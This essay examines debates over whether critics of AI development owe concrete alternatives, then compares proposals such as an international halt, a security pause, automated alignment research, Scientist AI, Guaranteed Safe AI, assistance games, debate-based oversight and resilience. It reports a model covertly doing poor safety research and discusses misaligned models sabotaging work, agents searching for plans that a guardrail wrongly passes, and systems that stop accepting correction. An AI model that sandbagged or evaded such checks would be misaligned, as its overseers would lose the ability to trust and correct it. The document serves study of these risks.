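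A pessimist about alignment might say much the same today. This is a good defence of the claim that unregulated AI is dangerous. But Hibbard was also recommending regulation, and showing that a danger exists doesn't show that a particular remedy would reduce it. Yudkowsky was therefore entitled to ask for a concrete proposal, and Hibbard later wrote a draft regulation at the institute's request.

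Yudkowsky objected that the design would not work. Hibbard quotes him in the same thread as saying that an AI could meet Hibbard's goal with a happiness drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work until the AI was powerful enough to do this.

In a later version of the objection, the AI covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person. But knowing the difference wouldn't make the AI care about it, a distinction Yudkowsky later drew in his reply to Barnett.

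Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, admitted that the AI in his design would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This flaw is different from the one with the smiling faces, but close to the drug in Yudkowsky's 2003 objection. Yudkowsky had no working design of his own in the eleven years the flaw had been there, but this made no difference to whether Hibbard's would work.

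The dispute also illustrates a drawback of demanding concrete proposals. People who offer them are easier to criticize than people who stay vague. When Hibbard complained about the criticism, Yudkowsky (2006) explained in *Two draft papers* that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published one that Yudkowsky could quote. If every flaw in a proposal counts as a defeat for the person who made it, fewer people will offer proposals.

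### Who has to prove what

Later in *Two draft papers*, the two men argued about the burden of proof. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a different algorithm that somehow didn't have the problem. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had shown only that some primitive systems fail, not that there was a general problem. Both had a point. Anyone who says that every system of some kind will fail needs an argument that covers them all, but it isn't enough to answer that a better version will be safe without describing it.

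In his essay on the "Scary Idea", Goertzel put the burden of proof on the pessimists, objecting that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. He was demanding an argument rather than an alternative, which is fair even in a purely factual dispute.

In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel recalls asking Anna Salamon of the institute why superhuman AI built without a theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. By his account, she answered that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to pick one at random. She then made the weaker claim that there was some risk, so people should be very careful.

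"Almost sure" and "some risk" are very different claims, and Goertzel was right to object to the switch. He asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded that the idea was a common view there and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

But Goertzel also said that he would stop his work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive to humanity. That sets the bar too high, because a risk can be worth avoiding long before it is probable. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a successful project would be good. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead is worthwhile on average only if

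1,000 × p < 1 × (1 − p),

which means that *p* must be below about 0.1%. A critic who could show a 1% risk would have shown more than enough.

The burden of proof works differently for beliefs and for actions. In a factual dispute, stronger claims need more evidence, whichever side makes them. In a decision, the burden depends on how much harm each mistake would do and who would suffer it. A drug company, for instance, has to test a new drug before selling it, even if no doctor has proved that it is poisonous.

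Goertzel answers that not building AI also does harm. People die every day, often of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and he wrote that anyone who avoids building it because of speculative concerns is "killing my grandma". This increases the benefit of success in the calculation. If a catastrophe were only ten times as bad as success would be good, going ahead would be worthwhile at any risk below about 9%. That threshold is much higher than before, but still far below "most probably".

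In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) set out an alternative in more detail. They doubt that any method can guarantee friendliness, so they look for ways to improve the odds, such as teaching an AI ethics in stages, through rich interaction with people, and keeping the early part of its self-improvement slow. They aim to create systems that are "significantly more likely than not" to be friendly. Their proposals do answer the question of what to do instead. But a 70% chance of friendliness would presumably meet their standard, which is strangely low for a technology that they say could dispense with humanity altogether.

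### Karnofsky's tools

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* contains both a criticism and an alternative. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 90%. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

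His alternative was to build tools instead of agents. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who doesn't like it can ask for another. A far more capable AI could work in the same way:

1. It calculates which action would best achieve a stated aim, using a fixed set of data.
2. It shows people that action, along with its likely consequences and some other options.

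An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. Karnofsky complained that the institute had published almost nothing on why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that showing people a plan is much harder than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein would fold as predicted. Developers could reward the tool for giving people accurate beliefs about its predictions, but that can go wrong too. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells him that he will certainly die of it soon, so he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

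He also thought it unfair to blame the institute for not having discussed tools. Many respected people had an "obvious" solution to the dangers of AI, and nearly all of them had a different one. Ray Kurzweil's, for example, was to merge people with machines. Nobody can respond to every alternative in advance, so it is reasonable to ask for some sign that a particular one deserves attention.

Karnofsky's 90% estimate was, unusually, more pessimistic than Yudkowsky's own view. Yudkowsky asked what Karnofsky could know in advance that all those careful experts would miss. Like Goertzel, he was asking for evidence, and Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the number.

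Karnofsky later lost much of his confidence in tools. According to Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he had assumed that experts ignored the institute because they knew of a strong objection to its views, and guessed that the objection was about tools and agents. When he got to know people in the field, he found that most AI researchers were not interested in the subject, and he saw none of them making his argument. Learning more about deep learning and reinforcement learning also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that it might be extremely hard to see how either kind of system reached its answers. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, says that he went from being sceptical about supporting work on AI risk to advocating it.

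The problems with his alternative didn't invalidate his criticism. If untested plans tend to fail, they do so whether or not tools are practical, and the weaknesses in the tool proposal didn't make the institute's plan any safer.

Still, the proposal was useful because it turned a vague disagreement into two fairly clear questions, whether developers can separate planning from acting and whether people can understand the plans. The best argument for using the demand as a test of understanding is that a concrete answer can show where each side thinks the obstacle is, even if the answer is wrong.

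The demand for a concrete alternative is a much less reliable test of who is right, because people can spot a problem without being able to build something better. Karnofsky ran a charity evaluator and had never built an AI, but his worry about untested plans was reasonable. Goertzel had spent years building AI systems, but that didn't settle whether a superhuman one would be safe.

The demand can also come too early for anybody to meet it. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn wanted researchers to develop "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Karnofsky felt that some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. If he was right, it would also have been unfair to expect a detailed alternative from the institute's critics.

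### A 10% chance or a 40% chance

The demand is most useful when people have to choose. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, a post that Kaj Sotala co-wrote, considers the institute's aim of completing a theory of safe AI and then building the AI before anyone else. The post supposes that this has a 10% chance of achieving full safety. The alternative is a stopgap for the messier systems that other developers are likely to build first, with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety. If an effort that fails gives no safety at all, the comparison is:

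- complete theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
- partial measure: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

With these numbers, the partial measure is better, but the numbers are only illustrations. If *s* is the probability of safety when developers get the partial measure working, the measure is better only if 0.40 × *s* is more than 0.10, so *s* must be more than 25%.

| Safety from the partial measure | Overall chance of safety | Better choice |
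|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | Partial measure |
| 25% | 0.10 | Equal |
| 10% | 0.04 | Complete theory |
| 1% | 0.004 | Complete theory |

Yudkowsky essentially replied, in a comment on the post, that the bottom of this table is the realistic part. He had seen many ideas whose inventors thought they had a 40% chance of working, and he was sure their real chance was zero. He denied holding out for perfection.

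His reasoning was that rare failures add up, in this case for an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. For the AI to have a 40% chance of keeping its goals, the independent risk of corrupting them at each change would have to be about 0.9 in a billion:

(1 − 0.0000000009)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.4.

So a measure would have to be almost perfect at every step to give even 40% safety, and a rough one would be nearly useless.

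This argument is strong if the AI makes so many changes, each carries a separate risk, and nobody can repair the damage. With only ten changes, a 5% risk at each leaves about a 60% chance of success (0.95^10). Someone who expects a limited series of systems, with people testing and correcting each one, will therefore rate partial measures much more highly. The disagreement about alternatives is largely a factual one about how AI will develop.

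Sotala and his co-author allow for this. They accept that the complete theory might be the right choice if the first AGI will almost certainly improve itself explosively soon after someone builds it. They add that when people say "99%" based on intuition, it really means "70%". But even 70% would reverse their ranking. If there is a 70% chance that the partial measure is useless and a 30% chance that it gives the promised 40%, it gives 12% on average. Its overall value is then 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048, less than half that of the complete theory. The partial measure wins only if the chance that it is useless is below 37.5%.

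Their suggestion that people should work on both is harder to fault. If the two efforts were independent and neither took resources from the other, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24%. Even a useless partial measure would leave the original 10% unchanged, unless it made somebody confident enough to run a system they would otherwise have left off. Yudkowsky saw some value in extra safeguards as a signal for developers to abandon an approach, but he thought it suicidal to use them to patch the AI and carry on.

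### "Don't build it" is an alternative

The council could close the bridge without building another. Similarly, a pessimist who answers "Don't build it" has named an alternative, even if it isn't the kind the questioner wanted.

People still have to compare a ban with the other options. They should consider what would happen if governments attempted one, which may be very different from what would happen if everybody obeyed it. Goertzel and Pitt expected a ban to fail. They argued that before a dramatic breakthrough, governments couldn't tell dangerous research from useful software such as search engines and trading programs, and that after one, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would carry on. A ban that only the more careful countries obeyed might leave the work to the less careful ones. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson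 added that trying to set up a world government to prevent a bad outcome seemed riskier overall than the outcome itself.

These are serious objections, but they depend partly on how hard it would be to monitor the work. Goertzel and Pitt thought monitoring would be nearly impossible. If Hibbard was right that the most dangerous systems need computers costing billions, inspectors would have far fewer places to watch.

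Slowing down is also an option. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Hibbard said it was impossible to slow AI progress because businesses, investors, armies and medical researchers all want it. Muehlhauser thought it would be very difficult but possible. He suggested persuading a few leading researchers to stop, as Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He also considered having governments treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but admitted that this might start an arms race instead.

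It matters who is choosing, because a company that decides not to build a system can't make that decision for everyone else. Its restraint may achieve little if a rival finishes the same system a month later, but it may achieve a great deal if the rival is years behind or would follow its example.

### When pessimists ask for a plan

Pessimists make the same demand of other people. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complained that humanity has no written plan for surviving AI. This would be as weak as the councillor's rebuttal if it were used to argue that alignment is impossible, since the lack of a plan today doesn't show that there can't be one. But it is a very strong challenge to the companies building the systems, because they have chosen to act, they know most about what they are building, and other people will share the consequences if they are wrong.

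The institute had to face this question too, because it hoped to build an AI as well as criticise other people's. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to finish first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anybody would enforce its friendly design without government action. Yudkowsky didn't have to answer in order to criticise Hibbard's design, but he did have to explain how the institute's plan would work before he could fairly ask people to support it.

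The following questions help to decide whether somebody owes an alternative, and who that is:

1. **Is the dispute only about whether a claim is true?** Ask for evidence. Nobody owes an alternative.
2. **Is somebody about to act?** That person owes a plan and a comparison with the other options, including not acting. They owe more if a failure would harm people who had no say.
3. **Is the critic recommending something, such as a ban or a different design?** The critic then owes an account of what it would achieve in practice and how it might fail.
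4. **Does somebody have to decide before anyone has a good alternative?** Finding the options is mainly the decision-maker's job. The council can't leave the bridge open because the engineer has only found the crack.
5. **Is the real question whether the critic understands the problem?** A whole solution is too much to ask. In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky suggested a better exercise, which is to take one part of the problem and explain how you would solve it and how you would know that you had.

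## Compare the alternatives that have been proposed

People have proposed at least eight alternatives to carrying on as before. Some would stop or slow the building of powerful AI, others would build it differently, and one would prepare society for failures. Four questions make them easier to compare:

1. What exactly would people do?
2. Which difficulty would this avoid?
3. Which difficulty does the plan assume that somebody can solve?
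4. What would show that it is failing?

### An international halt

MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere until it can be done safely. In November 2025, members of its governance team published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China sign first and bring in other countries. The main limits are on training, which they measure in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

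| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training compute is low. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored sites. Countries could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build a superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facilities.

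The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because algorithms improve enough each year that developers need only about a third as much computing to reach the same ability. If that continued, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 (10^24/3^4) in four years. A few months later it would take less than 10^22, and a developer could build a prohibited system without asking anybody.

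A halt addresses the time claim because nobody has to finish alignment before a rival finishes a superintelligence, but somebody still has to solve alignment eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once the field has a track record of solving such problems over several years and experts agree that the methods work. They also want controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence.

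Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. In a post of 30 November 2026, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against stopping alone. Scher and colleagues agree, and estimate that a pause by the United States would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. So they want China to sign the agreement too, and both countries to verify what the other is doing. In a model described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), two firms race towards a disaster that neither wants. If they trust each other too little, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and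 racing to disaster are both stable, because each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With high trust, they are very unlikely to race forever. By increasing trust, inspections could therefore change what the firms do even if nobody's values change.

It remains unclear whether governments would ever agree. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". That is fair, but political will was also lacking for many policies that no government ever adopted. MIRI's better answer is a staged plan in which the two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

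Other critics fear that a halt might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives most of AI's current progress and would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become an "AI winter". In this view, never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this worry baffling and compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Her point is persuasive as long as the knowledge survives, because people who want what AI offers will still want it in twenty years. The history of neural networks also suggests that an AI winter can end.

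A halt would be failing if inspectors found secret training runs, if small computers could do what large ones do now, or if years passed without progress on alignment. It may also come too late. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025, and they wanted development to stop before any system could automate AI research. If such a system already exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

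### A pause until laboratories are secure

Christiano's proposal is narrower. As Patel summarises it, AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model and that let anyone who steals them run it.

Good security gives developers the option of stopping later, when they most need it. Christiano puts the chance that developers will have a superintelligence within a year, if they don't slow down, at about one in three. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and its newest model starts to behave alarmingly. It could spend those six months investigating. But if a rival has stolen the weights, the lead is gone, and the company may feel that it has to carry on.

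Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a longer pause, until security *and* alignment are ready. A company can hire expert hackers to test whether its secrets are safe, but nobody has an equally good test of whether alignment is ready. A pause for security alone might last a year or two, while a pause for both might last as long as MIRI's halt.

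Even with the shorter pause, somebody has to solve alignment afterwards. Christiano gives no current approach more than a 50% chance of working, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving. He sees the pause as a chance to proceed carefully, but isn't very confident that this will be enough.

One objection is that rivals will use the pause to catch up. The reply is that if they can steal everything, they will catch up anyway, and more cheaply. This is convincing if theft is likely and the pause is short, but less so if a rival is only a month behind and doesn't need to steal. Another objection, from the title page of Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, is that if developers pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". A pause that ends before anybody sees the danger might use up support for a later one. Christiano worries instead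 that a later pause will be much more painful because there will be far more to steal.

Some people prefer to slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for slower progress so that work on safety could keep up. By the end of November he was proposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one, and Anthropic had committed to try 14 days. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the median delay that each would cause:

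| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. He also estimated that delaying one large training run by six weeks, while research continued, would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days. So it matters what a company pauses, and Christiano's choice of algorithmic progress looks sensible.

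Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race.

### Getting AI to do the research

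Leike's plan doesn't require a halt. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves, people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The people checking the model's work could still understand it, because alignment research is what they know best. If people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model could too.

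The plan avoids having to oversee a superintelligence before anyone knows how. It assumes that developers can align a system of roughly human ability, and that the researcher will finish before somebody builds something much stronger.

Leike thinks the first assumption is close to being met. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts. Research also needs good judgement about which questions to pursue, and he admits that this may be hard to train. But in several areas he thinks progress is measurable. One measure is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and a strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%. If a new method lets the weak supervisor train the strong model to 84%, it has recovered

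(84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 80%

of the gap. An automated researcher could try hundreds of methods and keep those with the best scores. If its judgement is poor, Leike suggests letting it try many ideas, filtering the results, and having models repeat the most interesting experiments.

Hubinger calls this "a very good plan" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but gives four reasons why people must still work on the hard parts themselves:

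- Automation will be gradual, so when researchers reach the hard parts, much of the work may still need people.
- Aligning the automated researcher may itself require solving some of the hard problems.
- People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask of the researcher or whether it is doing well.
- The researcher may need more time than a race allows.

The third reason is easy to overlook. A manager who has never kept accounts can hire an accountant but will struggle to judge whether the accountant is any good.

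A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research in a field, they may all make the same mistake, and repeating an experiment many times won't reveal it. The commenter adds that judgement is part of every step of the work, so people can't inspect it separately. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, and people can't check every such choice. As models move beyond what people understand, there will also be less human work to anchor their judgement.

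Leike's best answer is that people can read a human-level AI researcher's work, which would supply some of the missing independence. That works while people have time to read it, but the plan is attractive largely because the models would do far more work than people could. Using models from different companies would also help, though they learn from much of the same writing. Hubinger suggests "control" as a second line of defence, which means making it as hard as possible for a misaligned model to sabotage the research, so that people can still get useful work from it.

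Scher and colleagues doubt that the timing will work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The central question about this plan is probably whether there is a level of ability high enough to help and low enough to be safe.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In one test, AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work on safety research is more worrying, because the plan can't succeed if models do that. It would be a clear sign that the plan was failing if a model's safety work fell further behind its other work, or if models kept confirming results that people later found to be wrong.

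### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, would build a different kind of AI system because he and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero think today's methods give systems goals that nobody intended. Imitating human writing may teach a system human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for answers that people like teaches it to influence them. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes developing intelligence while limiting the other two.

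The core of the design is a "Predictor", which estimates how likely statements are to be true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. Software turns documents into statements and separates facts from claims. An advertisement for a pill doesn't become "this pill cures colds". It becomes "the manufacturer claimed that this pill cures colds".
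2. Developers train the Predictor on this fixed collection to estimate probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. For harder questions, an "Explainer" suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor judges how likely they are.
4. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates whether releasing it would cause harm. If the answer would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent, the system withholds it.

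The first step affects what the system believes. Suppose 5% of such pills work, and manufacturers make the claim for 90% of pills that work and 80% of those that don't. The probability that an advertised pill works is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%.

A system that imitated advertisements would recommend the pill, whereas the Predictor would treat the advertisement as very weak evidence.

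The second step matters even more for safety. If developers rewarded a system whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to predict a bank run because the prediction would cause one. Bengio and colleagues propose "consequence-invariant" training, which forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after the system answers. The Predictor could still predict that its forecast would cause a bank run, but training would never have rewarded it for causing one.

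Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They argue that a Predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm on many different questions in a coordinated way. Suppose it would have to make 40 particular mistakes, each with a one-in-ten chance of arising by accident. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 40 would be 10^−40. But if one misunderstanding could produce all 40, the chance would be as high as the chance of that misunderstanding, perhaps one in a hundred. The proof therefore depends on an assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training doesn't favour them. Bengio and colleagues give arguments for this assumption, but experiments will have to test it because it concerns how real networks learn.

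Hubinger's observation that text-predicting models have stayed predictors offers some support. But those are ordinary language models, which imitate human writing in the way Bengio wants to avoid.

Many people first object that customers want agents, and that a system that only predicts will lose to agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early paper on the design, answers that a Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents by blocking actions it predicts will do harm. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than people had thought, and said he could have explained this better. In the current version, ordinary code that people can inspect would call the Predictor and supply whatever agency the system needs.

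But this brings back part of the problem. If an agent searches through a million plans for one that the guardrail will pass, it may find a harmful plan that the Predictor mistakenly rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such mistakes. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people. Their design is a serious answer to AI with hidden goals, but a much weaker one to an agent that exploits the Predictor's mistakes.

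The proposal is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the software in the first step must achieve but not how to write it. LawZero (2026) announced in July a gift of computing from the chip company NVIDIA to help train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. If those tests showed that the Predictor's errors consistently favoured one outcome, or that it understated the same kind of harm on many unrelated questions, the main safety argument would be in doubt.

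### Guaranteed Safe AI

Another proposal is to require proof about what a system will do. Großmann describes Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, as a combination of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes the river, the rainfall and the gates. The specification might be that the chance of flooding a nearby village stays below one in a million each year. The AI system proposes a way to control the gates and a proof that it meets the specification in the world model. The verifier, a much simpler program, checks the proof, and nobody uses the proposed method unless the proof passes.

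As with the insulin pump, the village's safety wouldn't depend on what the AI wants or how it works. This approach avoids much of the inner alignment problem, and the worst-case theorems don't rule it out.

Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on the world model and the specification, and that an accurate model of an open and changing world is a lot to assume. He gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless, but if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar binding process, the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

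If there is a 1% chance that the dam's world model is wrong in a way that matters, the real risk of a flood could be nearly 1%, even though the proof puts it at one in a million. A stronger proof would hardly reduce that risk, since almost all of it comes from possible errors in the model.

Supporters can reply that people know how to test models of rivers but not an AI system's motives. This is a good reply for dams, insulin pumps and power stations. But nobody has a model of everything a system might affect when it runs a company or does research. The approach would be failing if events with a near-zero probability in the model kept happening, or if verifiers passed only systems too limited to be useful.

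### Assistance games

Guaranteed Safe AI requires somebody to write the specification. Stuart Russell would instead build a machine that treats the specification as unknown. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the goal of getting what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine learns from what the person does, and has a reason to ask before it acts and to let the person stop it.

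Suppose a household robot finds a box of old letters. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner wants them gone, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that she treasures them, in which case throwing them out would be worth −30. Its options are:

- throw them out: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2
- leave them: 0
- propose it and let her decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Letting her decide is best because she will stop the robot exactly when it is wrong. In general, if U is the value of an action to a person who always knows her own mind, deferring to her yields max(U, 0), which on average is at least as high as U, the value of acting without asking, or zero, the value of doing nothing. The robot accepts correction because that serves its goal, so nobody has to add obedience as a separate rule.

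If people make mistakes, a robot that becomes confident enough may stop asking them. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. With the robot's original beliefs, asking her is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (−30) = 6.6, which is still much better than 2. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that she wants the letters gone, throwing them out is worth 9.6 and asking is worth only about 8.9, so it throws them out without asking.

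If the robot is right to be 99% sure, that is what a good assistant would do. But it could be just as sure because it has misunderstood her, and then it would ignore the correction it needs. The design's safety depends on the robot's uncertainty being reasonable, which brings back the problem of inferring what people want. Großmann similarly objects that behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of what people intend or value.

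Russell's view of perfect alignment suggests a reply. If no machine can know exactly what people want, a well-designed one should never become certain of what they want on any important matter. Developers could also make it assume that its understanding of people may be wrong in ways it hasn't thought of. But nobody has shown how to give a very capable system this doubt and preserve it through training. Testers could check for failure by giving a system misleading evidence about its user and then seeing whether it accepts correction. If more capable systems accepted fewer corrections, that would be serious evidence against the approach.

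### Oversight backed by theory

Geoffrey Irving's organisation, Resolution, works on oversight backed by theory. Researchers would prove that an oversight method works under stated conditions, then test whether real models meet those conditions. They would do this instead of relying on experiments to show that a method works on today's models, because those experiments stop being informative when people can no longer grade the results.

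Debate shows what a theory can add. Suppose a system is defending the earlier 1,000-step argument with one false step, and has to state what the argument has established by the halfway point. The opposing system then chooses the half that contains the mistake, and they divide that half in the same way. Because 2^10 is 1,024, ten rounds leave a single step, and the judge checks only that one. In theory, a person could oversee an argument a thousand times longer than any they could check themselves.

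This requires the opposing system to always know which half contains the mistake. With obfuscated arguments it doesn't know, so a useful theorem would have to establish either when an honest system can find the flaw or how to forbid arguments in which it can't. Nobody has proved such a theorem yet.

Like Guaranteed Safe AI, this approach replaces trust in an AI system with trust in an argument, but it doesn't need a model of the whole world. It assumes that the theory's conditions will hold for real systems and that the theory will be developed in time. The second assumption looks doubtful if superintelligence is as close as Irving expects.

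AI may help prove the theorems. A computer can check the proofs, so it would catch a false step even if every copy of a model made the same mistake. People would still have to decide whether the theorem describes real oversight. An incomplete theory would be useful too, because experimenters could test the conditions it lists. For instance, they could hide errors in long arguments and measure how often the opposing system finds them. If it found a smaller share as both systems became more capable, that would be a strong sign that the method wouldn't scale.

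### Resilience

The other proposals aim for a point when building superintelligence becomes safe. Großmann thinks this point may never come and that society should prepare for failures. He treats AI safety as ongoing work, more like public health than a mathematical problem.

One of his examples is a program that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one records slightly more in the first month. The program sends more officers there, the officers record more crime, and the program sends still more. The program is doing what its designers asked, and every recorded crime is real. The fault lies in the feedback loop between the program and the city, so inspecting the program alone might not reveal it. A city could catch the mistake by sending some patrols at random and comparing the results.

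Großmann wants to look for such effects before and after an AI system's release. Researchers would simulate groups of agents that compete or share resources, and test whether rules, penalties and repairs keep the group stable. Developers and public institutions would respond together when something went wrong, for example if AI agents flooded an office with applications. Whoever deploys an agent or gives it resources would remain identifiable and responsible for what it does.

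This avoids having to guarantee that AI will never fail, but it assumes that people can survive the failures, learn from them and recover. Scher and colleagues argue that this assumption is false for some technologies. Attack may be much cheaper than defence, as it may be with biological weapons, and even where defence wins eventually, attackers may have the advantage for a while.

Großmann argues that people who care only about catastrophes assume somebody can identify the catastrophic risks in advance, when small harms can combine and grow in a complicated society. He also warns that waiting for a solution to alignment may delay measures that people need now. Both are good reasons to build resilience, but they don't show resilience would be enough against a system able to take control. Großmann doesn't claim it would, since he wants technical alignment to continue alongside it. Rising damage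 from each incident, or longer recovery times, would show that society was falling behind.

### Which proposals fit together

| Proposal | What people would do | What it avoids | What it assumes | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Ban large training runs and some research | The race against time | States agree and can verify; somebody solves alignment later | Secret projects, or no progress on alignment |
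| Pause for security | Stop improving algorithms until secrets are safe | Theft that makes slowing down impossible | Rivals don't catch up first; alignment follows | Leaks continue, or the pause ends with nothing fixed |
| Automated alignment research | Build a trusted AI researcher as good as people | Aligning a superintelligence directly | A system can be both useful and safe; its errors get caught | Covertly poor work, or shared errors found late |
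| Scientist AI | Train a predictor with no stake in outcomes | Hidden goals | Dangerous predictors are rare; honest errors are tolerable | Errors that all lean the same way |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Act only on plans with a checked proof | Trusting the AI's motives | An accurate world model and specification | "Impossible" events happen |
| Assistance games | Build machines that are unsure what people want | Writing down a complete goal | The machine stays reasonably unsure | Stronger systems accept less correction |
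| Theory-backed oversight | Prove when oversight works, then test the conditions | Relying only on results people can grade | Real systems meet the conditions, in time | Honest systems miss more hidden errors |
| Resilience | Monitor society and repair harm | The need for a perfect guarantee | People can recover from failures | Worse incidents, slower recovery |

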